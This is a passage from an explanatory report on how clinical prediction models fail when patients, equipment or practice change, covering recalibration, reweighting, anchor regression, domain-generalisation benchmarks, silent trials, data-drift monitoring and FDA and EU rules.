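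The correction fails if the disease looks different at the new hospital. Suppose a shadow appears in 60% of pneumonia patients at the old hospital but only 30% at the new one, where patients arrive earlier in their illness. At both hospitals, it appears in 10% of patients without pneumonia. The prevalences are 34.2% and 1.2%, as before.

| Patients at the new hospital | Corrected prediction | True risk |
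|---|---|---|
| With the shadow | 6.8% | 3.5% |
| Without the shadow | 0.5% | 0.9% |

After the correction, the predicted risk is about twice the true value for one group and about half the true value for the other. The average prediction is still 1.2%, so a hospital that compared only total predicted and actual cases would not notice the errors. The real Mount Sinai and NIH collections probably have this problem, because Mount Sinai's patients were sicker and its labels were looser.

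Even when the correction is right, it doesn't change how the model ranks patients.

### Reweighting the training cases

Ulichney and Coston used the importance weight p_new(X) / p_old(X) to estimate a model's error under covariate shift. Developers can also retrain a model with these weights, so that the kinds of patients who are more common at the new hospital than in the original data count for more.

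Suppose 80% of 1,000 training patients are under 60, but only 20% of the new hospital's patients are. Each younger training patient gets a weight of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, and each older one gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The 200 older patients then have four times as much total influence as the 800 younger ones.

This influence has a cost, because chance details of those 200 patients also count for more. Statisticians often estimate the cost with an effective sample size:

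(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² / (800 × 0.25² + 200 × 4²) = 308

The reweighted data are about as informative as data from 308 equally weighted patients. If the training data had included only 20 older patients, the estimate would have been much worse.

Reweighting also makes little difference to a flexible model that has already learned the correct risk for both age groups. It is most useful for a simple model that cannot fit both groups well. It does not help when the link between the recorded data and the disease has changed, as in Butler and colleagues' fictional sepsis example.

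### Recalibrating and retraining on local patients

A hospital that has diagnoses for some of its own patients can recalibrate the model without knowing the type of shift in advance. It does this by fitting the equation that Liberski and colleagues used to measure drift (log-odds of the outcome = a + b × predicted log-odds) to those patients.

The prevalence correction is a special case in which b is 1 and a is the logarithm of the ratio of prevalence odds (−3.76 in the pneumonia example). Fitting a and b to real outcomes can also correct for a general change in risk from better treatment, or for predictions that are too extreme.

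Recalibration needs relatively few patients because it estimates only two numbers, but its precision depends mostly on how many of those patients have the outcome. For a rare outcome, a hospital can estimate the overall level of risk to within a factor of about 1.5 with 25 such patients, and about 1.2 with 100. If 2% of patients have the outcome, the hospital needs records of about 5,000 patients to find 100.

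Recalibration can't restore a model's ability to rank patients, because it leaves them in the same order as long as the slope b is positive. To change the order, developers have to change the model's internal weights, which takes more data than recalibration.

How much more depends on how different the new hospital is. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, studied this with nine intensive-care databases from the United States, Europe and China, covering about 400,000 patients. One task was to predict a patient's creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, 24 hours ahead. They tested models built on outside data alone, the same models refitted to local patients, and models built only on local patients. The best choice changed as local data accumulated:

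| Local patients available | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Very few | Use the outside model unchanged |
| More | Refit the outside model to local patients |
| Many | Ignore the outside data and train a new model |

The outside data were least useful for a children's intensive care unit in China, because the other databases contained mostly adults. A new model trained on fewer than 100 of the unit's patients predicted creatinine as well as the models trained on the large outside collection.

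Other tasks may need more patients. The databases contain about 25 observations per patient, so 100 patients can provide a couple of thousand training examples. In a task that requires a biopsy, each patient might provide only one. Hospitals also measure creatinine routinely, whereas a diagnosis may need an expert.

To refit a linear model, Londschien and colleagues chose weights β that minimised

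(squared errors on local patients) + α × (squared distance between β and the original weights)

A large α keeps the model close to the original, and a small α lets the local patients' data determine the weights. They chose α by repeatedly holding out some of the local patients. For models made of decision trees, they kept the rules that sort patients into branches and updated only the values at the ends of the branches. If no local patient reached the end of a branch, its value stayed the same.

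Outside data can also make a model worse. In a simulation by Xiong and colleagues, a method called TransGLM pulled the current model towards similar models from earlier periods, each built on 2,000 patients. Once the current period had 600 or more patients, TransGLM did worse than a model trained on the current patients alone.

### Pooling data from many hospitals

Developers can also train one model on several hospitals' data from the start. This exposes the model to more kinds of patients and machines, and it helps most if the hospital that will use the model contributes data. But if prevalence differs between the hospitals, the model can base its predictions on which hospital a patient came from, as happened with Zech's pneumonia model.

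Balancing the prevalence across hospitals removes that incentive, but it can't remove a shortcut that works at all of them. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, demonstrated this with intensive-care records from several American regions. They removed selected patients from the data so that men were much more likely than women to die in all three training regions, but less likely in the test region.

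| Region | Men who died | Women who died |
|---|---|---|
| Midwest (training) | 80% | 5% |
| West (training) | 70% | 10% |
| Northeast (training) | 60% | 15% |
| South (test) | 10% | 50% |

An ordinary model trained on the three pooled regions had an AUROC of 0.652 in the South. Leaving out the patient's sex as an input raised this to 0.766. A model trained on Southern patients scored 0.886 without that input, so leaving it out recovered only part of the loss. Each patient's sex may still have been predictable from the other measurements.

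More variety among training hospitals can help a model avoid a shortcut. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues altered patients' recorded weight so that it predicted death in the training regions but misled the model in the South. When they made the strength of this false link vary more between training regions, the ordinary model's AUROC in the South rose from 0.388 to 0.556. A link whose strength varies widely between regions is less useful for making predictions across all of them.

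### Looking for features that are stable across hospitals

Ordinary training minimises the average error over all cases, regardless of which hospital they came from. Domain generalisation methods use the hospital labels to train a model that should also work at hospitals absent from the training data.

Worst-group training, or Group DRO, minimises the error at whichever training hospital currently has the highest error. This prevents a large hospital from dominating the average, but the model still learns only from the training hospitals. A shortcut that works at all of them also lowers the highest error, so the model can still rely on it.

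Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) trains a model to use features that should have the same weight everywhere. Suppose a prescription for donepezil multiplies the odds of severe dementia by ten at one hospital and by two at another, while each extra year of age has the same effect at both. IRM penalises the model for using the prescription, because no single weight is best at both hospitals. But it can detect an unstable feature only if its best weight differs between the training hospitals.

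Causal selection uses knowledge of how the data arise to choose which variables a model relies on. Butler and colleagues use lung cancer as an example. Smoking raises the risk of cancer, and cancer often causes weight loss. If a country widens its screening programme, doctors will find more cancers before patients lose weight, so weight loss will become a weaker sign of the disease. Smoking should be a more stable predictor. Leaving out weight loss makes the model less vulnerable to a change in screening, but it discards useful information wherever screening stays the same.

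Researchers can search for stable predictors automatically, using statistical tests to check which sets of predictors have the same relationship with the outcome at every hospital. Testing every set is impractical when there are many predictors, because 20 predictors can form more than a million sets. The tests also rely on assumptions about how the data are distributed.

Anchor regression, the method that Londschien and colleagues applied, is a compromise. It minimises the following total, added up over all the training hospitals:

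(sum of squared errors) + (γ − 1) × (number of patients) × (average error)²

When γ is 1, this is ordinary training. A higher γ adds a penalty if predictions at a hospital are too high or too low on average. Suppose two hospitals have 100 patients each. Model A has an average squared error of 1.2, and its predictions are right on average at both hospitals. Model B has an average squared error of 1.0, but its predictions average 0.5 too high at one hospital and 0.5 too low at the other.

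| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Total when γ = 1 | 240 | 200 |
| Total when γ = 4 | 240 | 200 + 3 × (25 + 25) = 350 |

Ordinary training selects model B, while anchor regression with γ = 4 selects model A. In theory, a linear model trained with anchor regression has the lowest worst-case error at new hospitals that differ in the same ways as the training hospitals but by more, up to a limit set by γ. The guarantee does not cover a new kind of difference, such as a scanner artefact that none of the training hospitals had.

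### Do these methods beat ordinary training?

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) presents ten datasets in which the training and test cases differ in realistic ways. One, Camelyon17, contains about 456,000 small images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals. The task is to identify whether an image contains tumour tissue. With ordinary training, the model correctly classified 93.2% of held-out images from the training hospitals and 70.3% of images from a hospital not used in training.

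Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test on chest X-rays, training models on two American collections, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, and testing them on PadChest, which comes from outside the United States. The table also includes CORAL, a method that penalises differences between hospitals in the averages of a network's internal features and in how those features vary together.

| Training method | Tumour images, unseen hospital (accuracy) | Eight X-ray labels, PadChest (average AUROC) | Pneumonia alone, PadChest (AUROC) |
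|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.3% | 0.862 | 0.718 |
| Worst-group | 68.4% | 0.856 | 0.725 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 64.2% | 0.857 | 0.711 |
| CORAL | 59.5% | 0.855 | 0.756 |
| Ordinary, trained on PadChest | – | 0.894 | 0.841 |

None of the three alternatives beat ordinary training in every column. CORAL did best on pneumonia and worst on tumours. Scores on the tumour images had a standard deviation of 6 to 8 percentage points across repeated runs of the same method, so the smaller differences in that column could be due to chance. Using data from the hospital's own patients improved the X-ray scores much more than any change of training method (last row).

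Zhang and colleagues tested eight methods, including ordinary training. On unaltered intensive-care records, the ordinary model did as well in the South as one trained there, so the other methods had no drop in performance to correct. Training models to rely more heavily on stable features made them perform worse on these records.

The alternatives did better than ordinary training when the researchers created an extreme shortcut by adding a false measurement. It matched the outcome in 80% to 100% of training patients, depending on the region, but in only 10% of test patients. Ordinary training scored 0.305, much worse than chance, and the best alternative scored 0.400. A model that was not given the false measurement scored about 0.87, so even the best alternative recovered little of the lost performance.

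The researchers gained more by changing how they chose the final model. They had tried several settings for each method and kept the model that did best on held-out patients from the training regions. When they instead kept the model that did best on a separate group of patients, among whom the false measurement was useless, the score for ordinary training rose from 0.305 to 0.678. The best alternative method, invariant risk minimisation, scored 0.733.

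Worst-group training had one clear success in the WILDS tests, on a dataset of online comments, where it raised accuracy for the worst-served group from 56.0% to 70.0%. Every group in that test also appeared in the training data, which suggests the method is better suited to neglected patient groups that are already represented there than to new hospitals. It also doesn't reliably make models fairer. Zhang and colleagues found no method that made models both fairer and more accurate overall in their tests, and methods that improved fairness in Boston often failed to do so elsewhere.

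A model can also adapt to a new hospital's images without being given their diagnoses. In self-learning, it labels the new images itself and then trains on those labels. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) reports that this improved results on Camelyon17, where all the test images come from one new hospital, but not on two non-medical datasets whose test data came from many sources. Self-learning may therefore suit a hospital that processes its own slides better than a referral centre that receives slides from dozens of laboratories. It could also reinforce the model's mistakes, because some of the labels it trains on will be wrong.

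### Results since 2025

Anchor regression has produced small but fairly consistent gains. When Londschien and colleagues used it with decision trees to predict creatinine, it reduced the squared error by about 1% at four of the nine databases and by about 3% in the Chinese children's unit. The gains look more useful when expressed in patients, because at some databases matching the improved model would take about twice as many local patients as matching the ordinary one.

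These gains depend on a good choice of γ, which a developer can't identify without outcomes from the new hospital. Londschien and colleagues tried choosing γ by leaving out one training database at a time. This usually gave a value between 1 and 4, which was reasonable for ordinary adult units but too low for the most unusual ones. They describe the models' accuracy at new hospitals as rather poor in general, and say that data from a few local patients would be highly beneficial.

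Zhang and Li (2026), in *Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift*, report a larger gain. They aim for "practice-invariant" representations, which keep information about the patient's body and discard traces of how a hospital tests, treats and documents. They trained a network on records from three hospitals and tested it on a fourth. As in one of the fairness methods, they trained a second network to identify the hospital from the first network's representations, and trained the first to make this harder. They also added a penalty for differences between hospitals in the best weights for the features in these representations, much as in invariant risk minimisation.

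| | Ordinary training | Practice-invariant training |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, training hospitals | 0.865 | 0.867 |
| AUROC, new hospital | 0.819 | 0.842 |
| Calibration error, new hospital | 0.055 | 0.039 |
| Accuracy in identifying the hospital | 72.1% | 39.7% |

The method raised AUROC at the new hospital by 2.3 points over ordinary training and by 3.0 points over a network first trained to fill in missing parts of patients' records. Removing either of the method's two parts reduced the gain over ordinary training by about a third to a half.

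The evidence is weak, though, because the paper reports results from only one new hospital and gives no margin of error for the scores. The result could depend on that hospital or on a lucky training run.

If a disease is much more common at one hospital, any feature that indicates the disease also helps identify the hospital. Removing all information about the hospital from the network would therefore, in principle, also remove much of the evidence for the disease. Removing hospital information is safer when the disease is about equally common at each hospital.

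### Preparing for changes that have not happened yet

The methods above deal with differences between hospitals. Xiong and colleagues designed ADAPT to protect a model against future changes at the same hospital, so that it needs retraining less often. It has three steps:

1. Fit a separate model to each past period and to the current one.
2. Form weighted mixtures of these models and keep the mixtures that still predict well on held-out current patients. Each one represents a plausible future.
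3. Choose the model whose error is lowest in the worst of those futures.

Suppose alcoholism had a weight of 0.4 in the oldest model and 0.8 in the current one. The mixtures allow any weight from 0.4 to 0.8, and ADAPT chooses one that limits the error whichever weight in that range turns out to be correct. If the correct weight later rises to 1.2, it falls outside the range ADAPT accounts for. Xiong and colleagues accept that ADAPT would not be enough on its own for an unprecedented event, such as a new pandemic.

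They tested it on their suicide-attempt data from Mass General Brigham (MGB) and on patients at Duke University's health system in North Carolina. All the models were trained at MGB. The middle two columns show how models from earlier years did on patients from 2020. The last column gives the loss as a share of a new model's advantage over chance, as before.

| Method | MGB, same year (AUROC) | MGB in 2020 (AUROC) | Duke in 2020 (AUROC) | Loss after eight years at MGB |
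|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 0.815 | 0.881 | 0.800 | 7.7% |
| All years pooled | 0.800 | 0.846 | 0.771 | 12.1% |
| Current year only | 0.763 | 0.829 | 0.758 | over 17% |
| Maximin | 0.730 | 0.808 | 0.730 | 5.2% |

Maximin is also designed for the worst case, but it doesn't discard past models that no longer work for current patients. Its accuracy fell the least over time, mainly because it was low to begin with. ADAPT lost less accuracy than the pooled model and was also more accurate from the start.

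The higher scores at Duke suggest that ADAPT's advantage extends to another health system, but its developers ran the tests themselves and covered only one outcome in two American systems. ADAPT needs only the weights of the old models, not the patients' records, so a hospital could use it even if it can't keep or share old data.

### Why a test set can't choose the best model

Random choices in training, such as a network's starting weights, further complicate all these comparisons because they can produce models that score equally well on the test set but work in different ways. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this underspecification, meaning that the training data and test score do not determine which of many possible models the developer gets.

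Under underspecification, a sound model could score as well as a flawed one, but nothing in training makes the sound one more likely. An unavoidable shortcut is different because the best possible test score depends on using it. If ink marks on the skin contain information that a photograph of the mole does not, every well-trained model will tend to use the ink.

D'Amour and colleagues built ten models to detect diabetic retinopathy, varying only the random starting values for the final stage of training, and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The models' AUROCs varied significantly more on these images than on the ordinary test set. Two models had almost identical calibration on each of the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one. The test on the new camera used only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the ordinary test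 set, but this difference did not easily explain the extra variation.

*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) found a more extreme example when it compared many models on the tumour images in Camelyon17. Among models with 95% accuracy on images from the training hospitals, accuracy on images from a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to about 95%. Strong augmentation of the training images reduced this spread but did not eliminate it. Pretraining on everyday photographs did not make accuracy at the training hospitals any better at predicting accuracy at the new one.

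Models can also disagree about individual patients. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 networks to predict acute kidney injury from the records of 703,782 American veterans, using three network designs and five random starts for each. The networks scored similarly on the ordinary test set. The researchers then altered the test records by shifting the time of day of every entry and removing blood tests not directly relevant to diagnosing kidney injury. Staff usually measure creatinine in the morning, so a measurement at another time can indicate that someone is already worried about the patient.

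All the networks did worse on the altered records, and their scores varied more. The researchers compared two networks that differed only in their random initialization. One was far more sensitive to the changes, and the alterations mostly changed the two networks' decisions about different patients. Some of the reaction may have been medically reasonable, because kidney function varies during the day and the removed tests contain real information. But that can't explain why two networks with the same design and training data reacted so differently.

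A developer can choose between such models by testing them on patients from another hospital, as Zhang and colleagues did with their separate group of patients. This helps only if the test hospital differs from the training hospitals in the same ways as the hospital that will use the model. Koh and colleagues also chose their model's settings using images from a separate source, and its accuracy on Camelyon17 still fell by 23 percentage points.

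Removing a clue that is likely to vary between hospitals can be more direct. When D'Amour and colleagues trained a kidney model without information about the time of day, it scored just as well on the ordinary test set. That information had therefore not measurably improved the original models, and their developers had no reason based on the test score to remove it.

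## Can a hospital detect the failure in time?

A hospital can catch a large failure before it affects patients by running the model on its own cases without showing clinicians the results. Smaller losses of accuracy are harder to catch because measuring them takes many confirmed diagnoses, which may arrive months later or never. Hospitals therefore often monitor the incoming data instead. This can show that something has changed, but the change may be harmless, and accuracy can also fall while the incoming data look the same.

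### Testing before use

A buyer may find little useful published evidence about a product. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, published in 2025, covers 36 products that analyse images of the eye. It found no peer-reviewed evidence for 19% of them, and only 38% of the published studies were independent of the manufacturer. For MONA's retinopathy system, which missed many of the milder cases in the London test, the review lists only retrospective evidence, with external validation in one country.

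The hospital can add to this evidence with a local validation, by running the model on its own past patients with known outcomes. This gives the model's sensitivity and specificity at the threshold the hospital plans to use. It also shows how many alarms staff would receive, how many cases the model would reject, and whether the predicted risks match the actual outcomes.

The estimate of sensitivity depends on how many of those patients had the disease. Suppose the model flags 45 of 50 diseased patients. Its sensitivity is 90%, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of

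0.90 ± 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 50) = 0.90 ± 0.083

The true sensitivity could therefore plausibly lie between 82% and 98%, so the model might miss as few as one in 50 diseased patients or almost one in five. The table gives the margin of error for other numbers of cases, and the number of patients a hospital would need to find that many cases if 2% of patients had the disease.

| Patients with the disease | Margin around a sensitivity of 90% | All patients needed |
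|---|---|---|
| 25 | ± 12 points | 1,250 |
| 50 | ± 8 points | 2,500 |
| 100 | ± 6 points | 5,000 |
| 400 | ± 3 points | 20,000 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases. The formula is rough for small samples and for sensitivities near 100%. The Wilson interval is more accurate, and gives a range of 79% to 96% for the 50 patients.

### What a silent trial can find

Past records may differ from the data a model receives in live use. A silent trial tests the model on live data without showing clinicians the output. A silent trial of the kidney-obstruction model described earlier revealed a fault unrelated to the patients.

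On held-out images from the original collection, that model had an AUROC of 0.90. In the silent trial, which ran from August to December 2020, its AUROC was 0.50 and it classified every kidney as obstructed. Adjusting for the children's ages and the affected side barely helped, because most of the loss came from the file format. The original images were JPEG files, which discard fine detail, and the new ones were PNG files, which keep it. When the developers converted the new images to JPEG, the AUROC rose to 0.85.

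Correcting the files did not fully restore the model's performance. The developers had set the threshold to give a sensitivity of about 90%. With the corrected files, sensitivity was 98% but specificity was 32%, compared with 69% in the original test. They then retrained the model on the old and new images together and ran a second silent trial. *The silent trial* reports an AUROC of 0.91, a specificity of 54% and a sensitivity of 97%, with an interval of 93% to 100%. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because that interval is about what the formula above gives for 75 separate patients. The 75 obstructed kidneys in the test came from only 28 children, and repeated scans of the same child tend to look alike.

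Hospitals have no standard way to run a silent trial. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) cites a review by Tikhomirov and colleagues that found no formal guidance for these trials in healthcare and wide differences in how researchers describe them. In the United States, the ethics board also has to decide whether the system counts as a medical device and, if it does, further oversight applies, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (2026).

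Local validation and silent trials cannot show whether patients benefit, because no clinician acts on the model's output. A randomised trial, like the one in Nairobi, can show this, but *AI as an intervention* (2025) notes that such trials are expensive and recommends that silent trials measure an outcome closely related to the one that matters. Local validation and silent trials also have the selective labels problem. If the model flags a patient whom doctors see no reason to test, nobody learns whether the model was right.

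### Why hospitals monitor the data instead of the accuracy

The direct way for a hospital to monitor a model is to keep comparing its predictions with what happens to patients. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues explain in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (2024) that this is often impractical because a diagnosis may take weeks or months to confirm, and paying experts to label images is expensive. Software can extract labels from doctors' reports, but a change in the patients may also make the software less accurate.

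Labelling a small sample each month takes less work, but the sample has to match the current mix of patients. Suppose a model is wrong for 10% of men and 30% of women, and the hospital checks 90 men and 10 women every month, which was its original patient mix. The measured error rate is 12%. If the mix reverses, the true error rate rises to 28%, but the monthly check still gives 12%. Kore and colleagues use a similar example to argue that hospitals should monitor the incoming data even when they also measure accuracy.

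Once doctors act on a model's warnings, they prevent some of the outcomes it predicted, which makes later records harder to interpret. Partly for this reason, monitoring systems usually compare recent data with data from a period when the model worked acceptably. *TRIAGE* (2026) recommends tracking the input data, the predicted risks and the model's confidence, and retesting the model on newly diagnosed patients from time to time.

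### A two-sample test, step by step

Recent patients always differ a little from earlier ones by chance. A two-sample test estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful*, used the following test on chest X-rays:

1. Take 200 reference X-rays and 200 recent ones.
2. Reduce each X-ray to a short list of numbers, either a summary of the network's internal features or the model's outputs.
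3. Calculate the distance between the two groups. The researchers used an approximation to maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which transforms the numbers in many ways before comparing the groups' averages. It can therefore detect a change in how spread out the values are, even if the average stays the same.
4. Mix all 400 X-rays, divide them at random into two groups of 200 and calculate the distance again. Do this 999 times.
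5. Count the random divisions whose distance was at least as large as the real one. If that count is b, the p-value is (1 + b) / 1,000.

If nothing has changed, the real division into old and new is equivalent to a random one, so its distance should be typical of random divisions. If 11 of the 999 random divisions gave a distance at least as large, the p-value is 0.012. This is below the usual cut-off of 0.05, so the system would raise an alarm.

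That cut-off also produces a false alarm in about 5% of tests when nothing has changed, so a hospital that tests one model every week should expect two or three false alarms a year. In Badea and colleagues' checks on unaltered X-rays, each monitor raised one or two false alarms in 30 tests.

### Large shifts that do no harm

An alarm may correctly detect a shift in the data that doesn't affect the model's accuracy. Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, tested the model PathGen-CLIP on lymph-node images from the five hospitals in Camelyon17. The model had not been trained on any of these images. Three hospitals used the same type of scanner and served as the reference. The other two each used a different type.

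The researchers drew 20 batches of 5,000 images from each of the other two hospitals. They measured each batch's distance from the reference images and divided it by the usual distance for a random batch of reference images.

| | Hospital 4 | Hospital 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Shift measured by MMD | about 25 times the usual | about 25 times the usual |
| Shift measured by Mahalanobis distance | about 130 times | about 270 times |
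| Change in AUROC | about −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.05 |
| Change in the model's confidence | −0.05 to −0.06 | +0.09 to +0.12 |

Images from both hospitals would have set off an alarm, but the model performed much worse at only one of them. At the other, where the shift was twice as large by one measure, the model did slightly better than on the reference images. The distance between two sets of images includes every difference in colour and texture, whether or not the model relies on it.

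The last row shows a score that can be calculated without diagnoses. It is twice the average distance, across all images, between the predicted probability of a tumour and 50%. The score is 0 if every prediction is 50% and 1 if every prediction is 0% or 100%. It rose and fell with accuracy.

This evidence is encouraging but weak. The batches from each hospital overlapped, so the study in effect compares two hospitals, not 40 batches. Half of the images in every batch showed a tumour, but in a clinic that proportion would vary, and the model's average confidence could change simply because more of the patients were plainly healthy. A model can also be confidently wrong. For example, a network that relies on chest drains to identify collapsed lungs might be very sure that a collapsed lung without a drain is normal.

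Badea and colleagues separated change from harm more strictly by altering a network's internal features only in ways that don't affect its final layer's result. The outputs stayed the same to at least 13 decimal places. A monitor of the internal features raised an alarm in all six tests, while a monitor of the outputs raised none.

The researchers also altered the X-rays themselves in 30 ways, such as blurring or brightening them, and tested each change on two models. The feature monitor detected 97% of these changes and the output monitor 52%. Output-based signals better predicted how much the errors in the predicted probabilities would grow, but a feature-based signal best predicted the loss of AUROC, so the right monitor depends on which kind of failure the hospital is more worried about. The changes were artificial, and both models scored below the study's own minimum AUROC of 0.75. Two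 better models later gave the same result when the researchers altered only the ignored features.

It is more dangerous when the model fails without triggering an alarm. In a pure concept shift, the model receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs as before, so monitoring either one detects nothing. The hospital can learn that the predictions are now wrong only from patients' outcomes.

### Detection on real hospital records

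Kore and colleagues tested monitoring on 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at Trillium Health Partners, a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada. When Covid-19 arrived, the average AUROC of their model, which looked for 14 findings, barely changed. A test that combined image features with model outputs did detect the change in the data, after a delay that the study does not quantify. Some delay was inevitable because the test compared samples from 30-day windows, and a window's average doesn't move much until the window fills with new patients.

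Covid-19 was not one of the 14 findings, so the steady AUROC does not show that the model coped well with it. An average over 14 findings can also hide a drop in performance on one of them. When the researchers changed the share of patients from each hospital site in another experiment, the average scores moved by less than 3%, while scores for single findings were more sensitive.

The test was also much more sensitive to some changes in the patients than to others. The researchers replaced a growing share of the recent X-rays with X-rays from one kind of patient. The test detected the change when they had replaced 5% of the sample with X-rays of people aged 18 to 35, but for people over 65 they had to replace 30%. They could not explain the difference, and warned that such a monitor might protect some groups less well than others.

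Sample size mattered even more. With 4,000 X-rays in each group, the test detected an increase in male patients once X-rays of men had replaced 40% of the sample. With 500 X-rays, it never detected the increase. A hospital that takes 50 chest X-rays a day would need 80 days to collect 4,000.

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 143,049 patients at seven hospitals in the Toronto area. Its model predicted whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks, and its monitor compared the model's recent outputs with earlier ones. The monitor found no shift across the pandemic period as a whole, but with a moving 14-day window it detected one in April 2020, during the first wave. A long window can therefore dilute a brief shift so much that the monitor misses it.

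The monitor also detected a shift when one hospital changed how often it ran blood tests for BNP, a marker of heart failure, and D-dimer, a marker of blood clots. These shifts worsened the model's performance. Among patients with respiratory disease, for example, its AUROC fell by 0.12. But the monitor found no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, the kind of change that Finlayson and colleagues warned about. This may be because the model did not depend much on troponin.

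Subasri and colleagues then simulated updating the model whenever the monitor raised an alarm, and found that this worked better than updating on a fixed schedule. They report that it raised AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic, compared with leaving the model unchanged. That figure is hard to believe, because AUROC can't exceed 1 and the unchanged model would have had to score 0.56 or less. It scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the disease groups they describe. The improvement is more credible than its reported size. A hospital could detect a shift without diagnoses, but it would need outcomes from the previous 60 days to update the model.

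A model tested on varied patients might later serve mostly one subgroup, such as people photographed with poor equipment. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (2024) points out that this shift is hard to detect because hospitals often don't measure the characteristics that define the subgroup.

### Tracing a drop to its cause

After an alarm or a confirmed loss of accuracy, the hospital has to work out what changed. One method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, to divide the loss between possible causes. Suppose a model loses 10 points of accuracy at a new hospital, where both the scanner and the way experts label images are different. Changing only the scanner would lower accuracy by 6 points, and changing only the labelling would lower it by 2. These separate losses add up to 8 points instead of 10 because each change makes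 the effect of the other worse.

- If the scanner changes first, it accounts for 6 points and the labelling for the remaining 4.
- If the labelling changes first, it accounts for 2 points and the scanner for the remaining 8.

The Shapley value is the average over both orders, which is 7 points for the scanner and 3 for the labelling.

No hospital has the new scanner with the old labelling. Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, estimated how networks would perform under such combinations, using importance weights that adjusted for one difference at a time. They studied networks that outline multiple sclerosis lesions on brain scans, using scans from 53 patients at four centres and hand-drawn outlines from seven experts. The table shows how much of the change in overlap between the networks'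 and experts' outlines they attributed to each cause, with standard deviations.

| What the researchers changed | Attributed to the images | Attributed to the labelling |
|---|---|---|
| The expert | 1.6% ± 7.1 | 7.4% ± 8.9 |
| The centre | 6.5% ± 9.1 | 2.6% ± 5.8 |

On average, the method attributed most of the drop in performance to the correct causes. But its results varied so much that it could easily mislead a hospital investigating a single drop. It also requires investigators to know the possible causes in advance and to have enough cases from the new site. Gordaliza and colleagues worry that these requirements could exclude hospitals with few resources.

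The experiments did not isolate the effect of a change in the patients. Researchers can estimate that effect by adjusting for recorded patient characteristics, as in the test of 104 cardiovascular models, but the effects of unrecorded differences cannot be separated from those of the other causes this way.

A fault in a hospital's data systems can look like a change in its patients. If the number of recorded BNP tests suddenly halves, doctors may be ordering fewer, or the link to the laboratory may have broken. Retraining the model might help in the first case, but in the second the hospital should repair the link. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of guessing the cause wrong, using a model that predicts which customers will leave a music-streaming service. Importance weighting estimated the model's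 current accuracy to within 0.01 (on a scale from 0 to 1) when customers really had become less active. When a simulated fault had erased records of their activity, the error was 0.16, larger than the error from assuming that accuracy had not changed.

Simple trials may be more practical than either method. The kidney team found the file-format problem by changing one suspected cause at a time until the model's performance recovered.

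### What regulators require

American rules on changing a model apply mainly to its manufacturer. A change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness normally needs a new application to the FDA. Since a December 2022 law change, the FDA has been able to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. The manufacturer can then make those changes, such as retraining on new data, without applying again. The FDA published its final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024. Subasri and colleagues still complained in 2025 that the rules did not clearly define which parts of a continually updated system may change.

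The FDA has done less on monitoring. In September 2025 it asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect and respond to drift, but the request imposed no requirements.

The European Union's AI Act gives duties to both manufacturers and hospitals, but it does not require either to measure a device's accuracy at a particular hospital. The Act treats an AI medical device as high-risk if the device needs an independent assessment before sale. The manufacturer must monitor how such a device performs in use. The hospital must follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system and report serious incidents. If the hospital controls the input data, it must also ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the device's purpose.

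These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had moved the start dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Separate EU rules already require manufacturers to monitor medical devices after sale.

### Can small hospitals afford repeated testing?

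The argument for repeated local testing is that only the hospital can find certain faults. A manufacturer's study could not have revealed that one hospital stored its ultrasound images as PNG files. Nor could it have given the right threshold for Epic's sepsis alarm, because that threshold differed widely between health systems. Test results also go out of date as patients, equipment and treatment change.

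Small hospitals may have too few patients and too little money to detect the failure in time. A hospital with 40 cases of a disease a year needs two and a half years to collect 100, and by then the model or the patients may have changed. Monitoring the inputs doesn't avoid this problem, because the tests often miss changes in small samples. Kore and colleagues accept that small institutions may have to choose between testing often and detecting small changes. Free software, such as the library by Fernández-Narro and colleagues that compares data between months or hospitals, removes some of the cost, but somebody still has to prepare the data, investigate the alarms and confirm diagnoses.

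A small test can still catch a gross failure, although the objection is strongest against precise measurement. In its original test, the kidney model correctly cleared 69% of unobstructed kidneys. If that rate had held in the silent trial, the chance of it wrongly flagging ten unrelated healthy children in a row would have been 0.31¹⁰, or about one in 120,000. Ten healthy children would therefore have been enough to show that something was badly wrong.

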